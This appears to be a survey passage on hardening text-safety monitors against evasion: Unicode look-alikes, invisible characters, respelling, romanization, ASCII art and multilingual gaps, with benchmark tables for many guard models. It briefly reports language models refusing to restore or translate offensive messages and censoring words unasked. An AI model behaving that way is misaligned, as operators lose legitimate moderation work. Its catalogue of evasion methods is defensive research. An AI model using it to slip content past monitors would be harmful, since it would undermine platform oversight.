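An operator can clean the messages a monitor scores, the examples used to train it, or both. Mady and colleagues varied the two separately with a detector built on the language model DeBERTa. They tested it on 672,000 RAID texts whose labels they never saw. The table shows how much AI text the detector caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Training data | Raw text at use | Cleaned text at use |
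|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Cleaned | 79.48% | 94.52% |

The low figure of 79.48% comes from a side effect of cleaning the training data. RAID contains twelve versions of each article, most of them altered. Some alterations change only characters or spaces, so cleaning turns those versions back into copies of the unaltered article. The program that removes duplicates then deletes them. In a sample of 1,892 rows, this removed 35.4%.

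The remaining training text contained no look-alike characters or zero-width spaces. The detector trained on it, when given raw text, detected 11.05% of AI texts with look-alikes and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw data instead raised these rates to 85.78% and 73.80%. Also cleaning the text before detection raised both to 96.98%, the same rate as for unaltered text.

The evidence for cleaning text at the time of use is strong, because each row of the table compares the same trained model on raw and cleaned input. Cleaning also improved Fast-DetectGPT, which works quite differently. Cleaning did little harm, since detection fell by at most 0.24 percentage points for nine of the twelve kinds of text and practically didn't change on two other benchmarks without such alterations.

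The case against cleaning the training data is weaker if the operator also cleans the input when the model is in use. The difference is then only about two percentage points, which is small compared with the variation of up to 10.68 points among three training runs with identical settings. Training on cleaned data is dangerous when the input is left raw, which can happen if someone installs the model without the cleaning program that came with it.

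### Asking a language model to restore the text

A table can replace only the characters it lists. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, tested whether language models could restore altered tweets without a table. They collected 2,433 altered spellings of 982 words from real offensive tweets and inserted them into hateful and harmless tweets from an existing collection, so that they could compare each restored tweet with its original. They also used 700 real altered tweets that people had restored.

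Two methods were tested with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. In the direct method, the model was prompted to replace look-alike characters with Latin letters. In the indirect method, a program first replaced every non-Latin character with an underscore, and the model then filled in the gaps. The table shows how similar the results were to the correct text, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Tweets with inserted spellings | Real altered tweets |
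|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Unidecode | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| cyrtranslit | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| NFKD | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| No restoration | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The Python packages Unidecode and cyrtranslit convert letters mainly by sound. Cyrillic р sounds like r, so they turn "apple" into "aprle" when its second p is Cyrillic. Cooper and colleagues did not include a table of look-alikes in their comparison, so their results do not show that a language model restores text better than such a table would.

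They then gave the 700 real tweets to four hate-speech classifiers and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The classifiers scored between 0.24 and 0.52 on the altered tweets. After direct restoration by GPT-4o-mini they scored between 0.56 and 0.69, almost as high as on the tweets restored by hand. Three of the four classifiers scored lower after indirect restoration by Llama than with no restoration. The indirect method gives the model little information when most of a word is missing, and 172 of the collected spellings contained no Latin letters.

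Both models sometimes replaced swear words with asterisks without being asked, which removed evidence a hate-speech classifier needs. In a sample of 200 tweets restored by the indirect method, underscores remained in 15 of GPT-4o-mini's results and 20 of Llama's, most often in hashtags. Llama sometimes refused the task, usually when the examples in the prompt contained offensive language. With the worst set of examples, it refused 95.1% of the tweets. GPT-4o-mini refused none in the same tests.

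Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably restore more. But a stronger model can still substitute the expected word for the one written, as ChatGPT and Gemini did with altered exam questions, so restoration is unsuitable for details such as account numbers. Running a model on every message also costs money, which an operator can reduce by sending it only the messages with foreign letters that the table could not resolve.

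### Training on altered text

Another approach is to train the monitor on altered examples and leave the message unchanged. This can cover changes unrelated to Unicode. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces rules that change Korean text by sound, shape, script or syllable order, or by inserting symbols. One harmless example turns 한국인 여러분 ("fellow Koreans") into 헌쿡인 열어분, which sounds similar. Every character in the altered version is ordinary Korean, so replacing look-alike characters from a table would not restore the original.

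A multilingual toxicity classifier trained on ordinary text had an F1 score of 95.06 out of 100 on ordinary text and 53.66 on altered text. Training on altered text instead raised the score on altered text to 89.57 without lowering the score on ordinary text. However, the same rules produced the altered text for both training and testing, so the classifier might miss more toxic text if a writer alters words in some other way.

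Preparing such data takes expert work for each language. Specialists in Korean linguistics reviewed 7,555 pairs of sentences and kept 2,294. Having a language model restore the sentences was not a good substitute. GPT-4.1, given five examples, scored 52.6 out of 100 on a measure of overlapping character sequences when it restored harmless altered sentences. Three native speakers averaged 82.1 on a sample of 500 sentences.

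Training works better against some alterations than others. In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) trained an AI-text detector on many kinds of altered text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 98.7% of AI texts with invisible characters but only 43.5% of those with look-alike characters. More training data does not always help. When Mady and colleagues gave their detector about six times as much of RAID's training data, detection rose by 0.55 percentage points on RAID but fell by 3.42 points on another benchmark, MAGE.

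### Reading the text as an image

A program can also draw the message as an image and give it to a model that reads text from pictures. A Cyrillic а then looks like a Latin a, invisible characters disappear, and Hebrew and English words appear in the order a person would see them in.

*Pixel-TTS* (2026) measures the benefit in a system that reads text aloud, replacing between 10% and 100% of the characters with look-alikes. The word error rate of a conventional system rose from 26.7% to 119.6% (it can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors), while that of an image-based system rose from 5.0% to 34.9%. With digits that resemble letters instead, the image-based system's error rate reached 77.2%. A digit such as 3 only roughly resembles a letter, so the two still look different when the text is turned into an image.

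Image-based models are harder to train. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared an image-based model, PIXEL, with BERT. PIXEL judged whether film reviews were positive with 85.9% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for BERT. They also trained each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with ten runs at each of six learning rates (the learning rate controls how much the model changes at each step). BERT trained successfully in every run, while PIXEL succeeded in at most nine of ten runs at any one learning rate and in none at the lowest and highest. When training succeeded, PIXEL lost much less accuracy than BERT on text with typing errors.

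The language of the messages matters too. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) reports that an image-based model did worse than a text-based one in languages with the Latin alphabet but better in languages with other scripts. Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *MIXAR*, trained an image-based model on eight languages and found it more resistant to altered spelling than text-based models. Display software silently switches to another font when the current one lacks a character, so the same message can produce different images on different computers. Their program avoids this by using a fixed set of fonts, but the reader's screen may still show a different image from the one the model sees.

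An operator can avoid training a new model by sending the image to a general-purpose one. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests this as a defence against prompt injection, in which text from an outside source contains instructions that an AI model may follow. An image typically uses about ten times as many tokens as the text it replaces, but the total cost at most doubled in these tests because most of the input was a long set of standing instructions. The increase would be larger for a monitor with a short policy. Models were most likely to misread identifiers, code and other exact strings, and could give a wrong answer with no sign of a problem.

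Converting a message to an image for the monitor is a poor choice when a chatbot will then receive the original text. The image leaves out invisible characters, but the chatbot still gets them. The operator has to either give the chatbot the image too or clean the text it receives.

### Unusual encoding as a warning sign

Cleaning removes signs that someone altered the message, and those signs can be evidence. Teja and colleagues built a second detector that uses them. Their program cleans a text and measures how much it changed, for example by counting the single-character edits between the two versions. The detector receives these measurements along with the original text.

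At a false-positive rate of 1%, this detector caught 92.1% of AI texts with look-alike characters, compared with 43.5% for the one trained on altered text alone. For paraphrased AI texts, it caught 85.4%, compared with 51.2%. The second gain is hard to explain, because cleaning characters does not undo a paraphrase.

The results may also depend on which texts were altered. The first detector's training data included alterations only in AI-written text. If Teja and colleagues trained the second detector the same way, it could have learned to treat altered characters as a sign of AI writing, which would produce false alarms on altered human writing. Testing it on both altered human text and altered AI text would show whether this happened. The test set contained only about 109 human texts, so a false-positive rate of 1% is about one text.

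Because harmful messages are rare, most messages with a warning sign can be harmless even when the sign is much more common in harmful ones. Suppose words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters occur in 10% of 1,000 harmful messages and 0.5% of 999,000 harmless ones. A monitor that looks for such words flags 100 harmful messages and 4,995 harmless ones. A flagged message is about 20 times as likely to be harmful as the average message, but 98% of flagged messages are harmless. It therefore makes sense to send them to a slower monitor or a human reviewer instead of blocking them.

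A count of all changes would single out many harmless messages, because NFKC changes the no-break spaces in French prices and the fractions in recipes. The operator can reduce this problem by counting only changes that ordinary writing rarely needs. Replacements in the look-alike step are more informative, and the operator can use the stored original to count them separately.

### Changes that leave the characters ordinary

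Replacing characters from a table cannot undo synonym substitution, because every character in the new words is correct. Shill and Nandi tested versions of AI texts with synonyms for about a fifth of the words. Binoculars detected 74% of the original AI texts but only 30% of these, and cleaning restored none of them. The two trained classifiers' detection rates fell much less, from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%, probably because they rely less on how predictable each word is.

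They also had a language model paraphrase each document before a detector scored it, hoping to overwrite whatever the writer had changed. This made detection worse. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on unaltered documents fell from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphrases reflected the paraphrasing model's style more than the original author's.

People can also draw large letters by arranging small characters over several lines. A monitor that reads the characters in order misses the large letters. *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art* (2024) reports that programs for reading text in images gave inconsistent results on such drawings. Shrinking or blurring the image can make the large letters easier to read, but it hides the small characters. A monitor has to check both, because the small characters may form a harmful message of their own.

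## Monitoring text in many languages

Character cleaning does not help with a language that the monitor handles poorly. A monitor may also fail on text that mixes languages, on words that the writer has respelled by sound, or on a language it usually handles well when that language is written in another script.

| Problem | Harmless example | What the monitor's training lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar language | مرحبا بالجميع (Arabic, "hello everyone") | Enough text in the language |
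| Transliteration | aap kaise hain for आप कैसे हैं (Hindi, "how are you?") | The language in this script |
| Mixed languages | Kal office mein meeting hai (Hindi and English, "there's a meeting at the office tomorrow") | The combination |
| Respelling by sound | 童鞋 for 同学 (Chinese, "classmate") | The link between the two spellings |

Transliteration means writing a language in the letters of another script. Romanization, which is transliteration into Latin letters, is often the normal way to write. *The Invisible Gap* (2026), a study of Indian languages, cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi and 73% of the Telugu was in Latin letters. Spelling varies from writer to writer, so कैसे may appear as "kaise" or "kese". Arabic writers also use digits for sounds that have no Latin letter, as in "mar7aba" for مرحبا ("hello"). Unicode normalization does not match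 these spellings to the originals, and a cleaning rule that replaces digits with the letters they resemble would damage "mar7aba".

Language mixing and script mixing can occur separately. The Hindi and English sentence in the table uses only Latin letters, so a script test does not flag it. Lee and colleagues give the Korean example "Gongbu mang했어요" ("I messed up my studying"), which is entirely Korean but half in Latin letters.

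People jokingly respell the Chinese word for "classmate" as 童鞋, which sounds similar but literally means "children's shoes". Respelling is common in ordinary writing elsewhere too. Lee and colleagues based their rules for altering Korean on examples from sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com. Multilingual models don't automatically handle such text better. After training on ordinary Korean, HateBERT, which was built from English Reddit posts, scored 66 out of 100 on altered text, 12 points more than a multilingual classifier given the same training in the same study.

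### PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and scores by language

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained PolyGuard, a family of monitors, on 1.91 million exchanges between people and chatbots in 17 languages. About three quarters were machine translations of an English collection, WildGuardMix, and the rest were natural conversations. Their test set, PolyGuardPrompts, contains 29,000 translated examples. The best PolyGuard model had an F1 score of 87 out of 100 for recognising harmful requests in this set, compared with 68 for Meta's Llama Guard 3.

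The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares PolyGuard with other monitors on RTP-LX, a separate collection of prompts in 40 languages. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Its strict setting treats controversial prompts as unsafe, and its loose setting treats them as safe. The table shows F1 scores.

| Monitor | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Average of 30 other languages |
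|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 52.9 | 37.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 86.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 43.9 |

An operator who tested WildGuard only in English would have no warning of its Arabic score. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, describes high English scores as a deceptive ceiling for this reason. Llama Guard 3 performs consistently across languages but poorly in all of them, so a small gap between languages does not show that a monitor works well.

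The setting also affects the gap between English and the 30 other languages, which for Qwen3Guard is 8 points on the strict setting and 31 on the loose one. One possible reason is that the model is less certain in languages with little training data, so more of its correct warnings fall into the middle category.

Results also vary greatly between tests. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that WildGuard scored 82.2 in English and 78.0 in Arabic, and that Qwen3Guard 8B scored higher in Arabic on the loose setting (91.1) than on the strict one (80.8). Operators can't choose a setting for Arabic from either set of scores alone, and would need to test on their own kind of messages.

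### Where the false alarms fall

A low F1 score can result from misses, false alarms or both. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, gives misses and false alarms separately for monitors with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Language group | Harmless flagged, 0.8B | Harmful missed, 0.8B | Harmless flagged, 4B | Harmful missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
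| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The Indic and Southeast Asian groups have both the most false alarms and the most misses. Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so these groups need a better model. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the problem to limited training data and recommends more harmless examples close to the boundary, at least for the Indic group.

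The group names may be broader than the set of languages tested. The report's overall averages are consistent with averaging over the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. If the figures come from that test, they don't cover Tamil or Vietnamese.

Training can cause a monitor to treat a script itself as a sign of harm, as happened with an early version of HaloGuard. Its developers had translated only the harmful examples into other languages, so nearly all the harmless text in the training data was in English. The model then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete certainty. The developers reduced the problem, but did not eliminate it, by translating a matching harmless example for each harmful one.

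The instructions for these translations required Hindi to be written in Devanagari and not romanized, so the additional Hindi data left out the form that most of the Hindi WhatsApp messages used.

### One message in three written forms

Measuring the effect of script alone requires the same messages in each script. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,049 test prompts in Bangla, which is spoken in Bangladesh and part of India, in three forms: Bangla script, Latin letters, and Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each system labelled safe.

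| System | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models, average | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard, a monitor for Indian languages, missed about twice as many prompts when they were written in Latin letters. Among the language models, Command A+'s miss rate rose from 49% to 88%, while Gemma 4's hardly changed. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer romanized prompts, but a monitor can do this by flagging more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones.

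Mixing languages had little effect, perhaps because of how Kabir and colleagues mixed them. A program replaced about 40% of the words in each prompt with translations and left the rest in Bangla script. Someone writing a mixed message on a phone may type all of it in Latin letters, which combines mixing with romanization.

Losses from mixing were larger in other tests. Kumar and colleagues found that, on one set of requests combining several languages, PolyGuard's F1 fell from 94 to 89 and the F1 of another monitor, MD Judge, fell from 91 to 50, while Llama Guard 3's stayed at 80. In their survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) also conclude that language models become less safe on mixed text.

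BanglaShield itself is a small classifier that Kabir and colleagues trained on all three forms. They also trained versions on one form at a time, with these F1 scores:

| Training text | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on romanized text | Tested on mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 39.4 | 76.3 |
| Romanized | 44.7 | 80.2 | 34.6 |
| Mixed | 81.2 | 42.9 | 85.9 |
| All three | 87.8 | 84.4 | 88.3 |

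A monitor therefore needs examples in each script that people use for a language. The underlying model, MuRIL, had already learned from pairs of texts in Indian scripts and Latin letters, but the safety training still did not transfer between scripts.

BanglaShield's miss rates of about 1% are probably lower than they would be in real use. Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 came from product complaints that a program had inserted into standard templates, so the classifier could recognise many safe prompts by their wording. A language model also produced the romanized text for both training and testing, which nobody checked by hand, and real writers spell less consistently than the model.

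### What translated tests leave out

Translation lets researchers test the same content in many languages at low cost. Kumar and colleagues had people rate the quality of 50 translations per language, and the average score was 81 out of 100. The majority verdict on whether a text was harmful was nearly always the same for the English and the translation. Individual raters agreed with one another much less, so some labels are debatable in any language.

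Even a few bad translations can distort a comparison of safety across languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million chatbot responses to the same prompts in ten languages. Overall translation quality had little connection with the safety gaps, but native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme results. Of 61 model configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data, so English is not always the safest language. The study measured chatbots' own safeguards, not separate monitors.

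Language models also tend to turn terse or slangy requests into polished, formal sentences when they translate, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*. Its developers told the translating model to first name the tone of each message and then preserve it. They also had to remove the model's refusals from the data, including one in Swahili that had been included as a harmless message. A second model, used to check the translations, rejected 29 of 30 accurate ones in Amharic.

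A monitor trained on translations may have an advantage on translated tests. PolyGuard scored 85 on PolyGuardPrompts, a translated test, after training only on translations and 65 after training only on natural conversations. On other multilingual tests, both versions scored about 75. The advantage may come from shared topics and style rather than translation, because the translated training and test examples come from the same English collection.

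Local text can contain harms that no English collection covers. BanglaSafe, one of Kabir and colleagues' sources, draws on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. The six language models labeled only 9% of its prompts correctly, the lowest share for any source. But most of these prompts belong in the highest of four severity levels, which the models rarely used for any source, so the 9% overstates the effect of local content.

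### Character changes across writing systems

Most experiments with altered characters use English. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve detectors of AI-written text in English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The character changes were insertions, substitutions, deletions and zero-width characters. The table gives F1 scores for six of the detectors across all eight languages.

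| Detector | Unaltered text | Altered characters |
|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa classifier | 99.96 | 98.26 |
| XLM-RoBERTa classifier | 99.95 | 97.92 |
| Biscope | 92.85 | 57.39 |
| GECScore | 83.22 | 31.02 |
| Binoculars | 75.87 | 45.62 |
| Log-likelihood | 66.89 | 26.84 |

When characters were altered, the mDeBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa classifiers, which are multilingual models trained for this task, lost very little performance. GECScore, Binoculars and log-likelihood depend on statistical features of the text. GECScore did about as badly on the altered text as a detector that gives every text the same label.

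Differences between languages were much smaller. Averaged over four detectors and eight kinds of alteration, F1 ranged from 41 in Russian to 47 in Chinese. Four of the eight alterations were paraphrases, so these averages don't isolate the effect of changing characters. Results varied more across alterations in Chinese and Arabic than in the European languages. Wu and colleagues attribute this to linguistic complexity, but the size of the unit may matter too, because a single Chinese character can be a whole word, which is rare for a Latin letter.

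The benchmark contains no harmful messages. Its main lesson for a monitor's operator is that the choice of detector can matter far more than the writing system, so it is worth testing several detectors before collecting data for each script.

### Translating, one multilingual monitor or several monitors

An operator can translate every message into English and check the translation, use one monitor for all languages, or run a separate monitor for each.

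| Approach | Main advantage | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Translate first | Can use a strong English monitor | Tone, wordplay and spelling; messages the translator refuses or gets wrong |
| One multilingual monitor | Does not have to identify the language | Accuracy in languages with few training examples |
| A monitor for each language | Can learn local expressions and spellings | Messages sent to the wrong monitor, and mixed messages that fit none |

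*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared these approaches on ten collections of human-written text in 17 languages. The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best ready-made classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 languages. This comparison favours translation, because the researchers picked the best options after seeing the results and translation had more options to pick from. Translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when they fixed the classifier in advance.

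Translation beat classifiers trained on the same kind of text as the test in only three of seven languages. It also helped least in languages with little text online, where translators are weaker and ready-made classifiers are scarce. An operator with labelled messages in a language should therefore consider training a classifier on them. Without such data, translation is a reasonable start for languages with plenty of text online.

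A monitor that translates messages before classifying them can fail without showing an error. Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some toxic messages, so the classifier received a refusal instead of the message. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language, but it improved detection mainly in languages with plenty of data. An operator who uses a language model to translate needs to detect refusals and send the original messages to another check.

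The choice of translator also affects how a text is labelled. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five language models classify about 4,500 Urdu texts and then their English translations. Some of the texts were in Latin letters or mixed with English. Between 15.9% and 31.6% of the labels changed, depending on the model. For 2.4% to 9.9% of the texts, the model labelled only the translation harmful. In a smaller test of 125 texts, 12% to 15% of labels changed with Google Translate and 19% to 25% with NLLB, an open translation model.

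When a message and its translation get different labels, either label could be wrong, because a translator can add an insult as well as lose one. Blocking a message if either version is flagged would catch more harmful messages, but it would also combine the false alarms from both versions. Sending disagreements to a reviewer is safer if the operator has enough reviewers who read the language.

Using a separate monitor for each language requires identifying the language correctly, which is hard for short or romanized messages. For example, "main" is an English word but also a common romanization of the Hindi word for "I". A multilingual monitor doesn't require this step, and an operator can still add a specialised monitor for any language the multilingual one handles badly.

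### An average that hides one language

Suppose a platform receives a million harmless messages in a day. Two percent are in a language for which the monitor has a false-positive rate of 20%, and the rate for all other messages is 1%.

| Messages | Number | False-positive rate | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2% language | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| All others | 980,000 | 1% | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 13,800 |

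Writers of one language send 2% of the messages but receive 29% of the false flags, a disparity that is easy to miss because the overall rate of 1.38% looks close to normal. If the errors are independent, someone who writes ten harmless messages in this language has an 89% chance of at least one false flag, compared with about 10% for everyone else.

The overall rate is also a poor guide to what to fix. Halving the false-positive rate for the language that makes up 2% of the text would prevent 2,000 false flags. Reducing the rate for everyone else from 1% to 0.8% would prevent 1,960. Either change would lower the overall rate by almost the same amount, but only the first would help the people who are wrongly flagged most often.

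The operator could raise the threshold for this language to cut its false-positive rate to 1%, or 200 false flags a day. Suppose this also cut the detection rate from 80% to 30%. Fewer people would have harmless messages blocked, but more would receive abuse. Speakers of different languages can thus get very unequal protection even when the false-positive rates are equal. As a compromise, the operator could block messages above the higher threshold and send those between the two thresholds to reviewers, who would then have to read 3,800 harmless messages a day as well as the harmful ones in that range.

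### Thresholds, testers and reviewers

Operators therefore need detection and false-positive rates for each combination of language and script. Hindi in Devanagari, Hindi in Latin letters and mixed messages should each have separate results. Even small groups need enough examples for a reliable measurement. A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 1% will usually flag between one and ten of 500 harmless messages, so its measured rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%. With 5,000 messages, the measured rate will usually fall between 0.7% and 1.3%.

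Native speakers should write or collect some of the test messages, including harmless slang, jokes and common respellings. They can also mark mistranslations and find words that are offensive in one region and ordinary in another. Benchmarks for a single language, such as *PL-Guard* (2025) for Polish, also help, but they may not resemble the messages on a particular platform.

A user's locale can help a monitor choose a threshold or number format, but it is weak evidence of a message's language. A phone set to American English may belong to someone who writes romanized Hindi to family and Spanish to colleagues. People can also change the setting, so a monitor should not become more lenient just because an account declares a certain locale. The monitor should estimate language and script from the message and use the locale only as a further clue. When the estimate is uncertain, it can apply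 the rules for both likely languages and send conflicting results to a person.

Human review is most useful for such doubtful cases. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a multilingual testing exercise, found language models promising as judges of chatbot answers but recommended human oversight for subtle or mixed cases. Reviewers need to read the language in the script the writer used, because a reviewer who sees only an English translation will repeat the translator's mistakes.

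Operators should also retest the monitor after Unicode updates, since a new version can add letters or change the table of look-alike characters. A change to two Arabic characters might affect many Arabic messages but barely change the monitor's overall results. Operators can keep a fixed set of harmless and harmful messages in every supported language and script, run the monitor on them before and after the update, and compare its verdicts separately for each language and script. The same test is worth running after a change of tokenizer or translator.

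### Restricting scripts

A platform could exclude many look-alike characters by accepting only certain scripts. This can make sense where the moderators read only one script or a field has a narrow purpose, such as a product code. It is also reasonable for usernames, and the restriction levels in Unicode's security standard are meant for such identifiers.

Restricting scripts does much more harm in messages. A Latin-only rule would block an Arabic speaker's greeting, a Korean address and a Greek letter in a physics question. A rule requiring Devanagari for Hindi would have blocked 83% of the Hindi messages in the patients' WhatsApp collection. A health service that imposed either rule could cut off people asking for help.

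A Latin-only rule would reduce the number of scripts but not the number of languages, and it can make monitoring harder. Bangla speakers who could no longer use their own script could still write Bangla in Latin letters. PolyGuard missed 60% of unsafe prompts in that form, compared with 33% in Bangla script.
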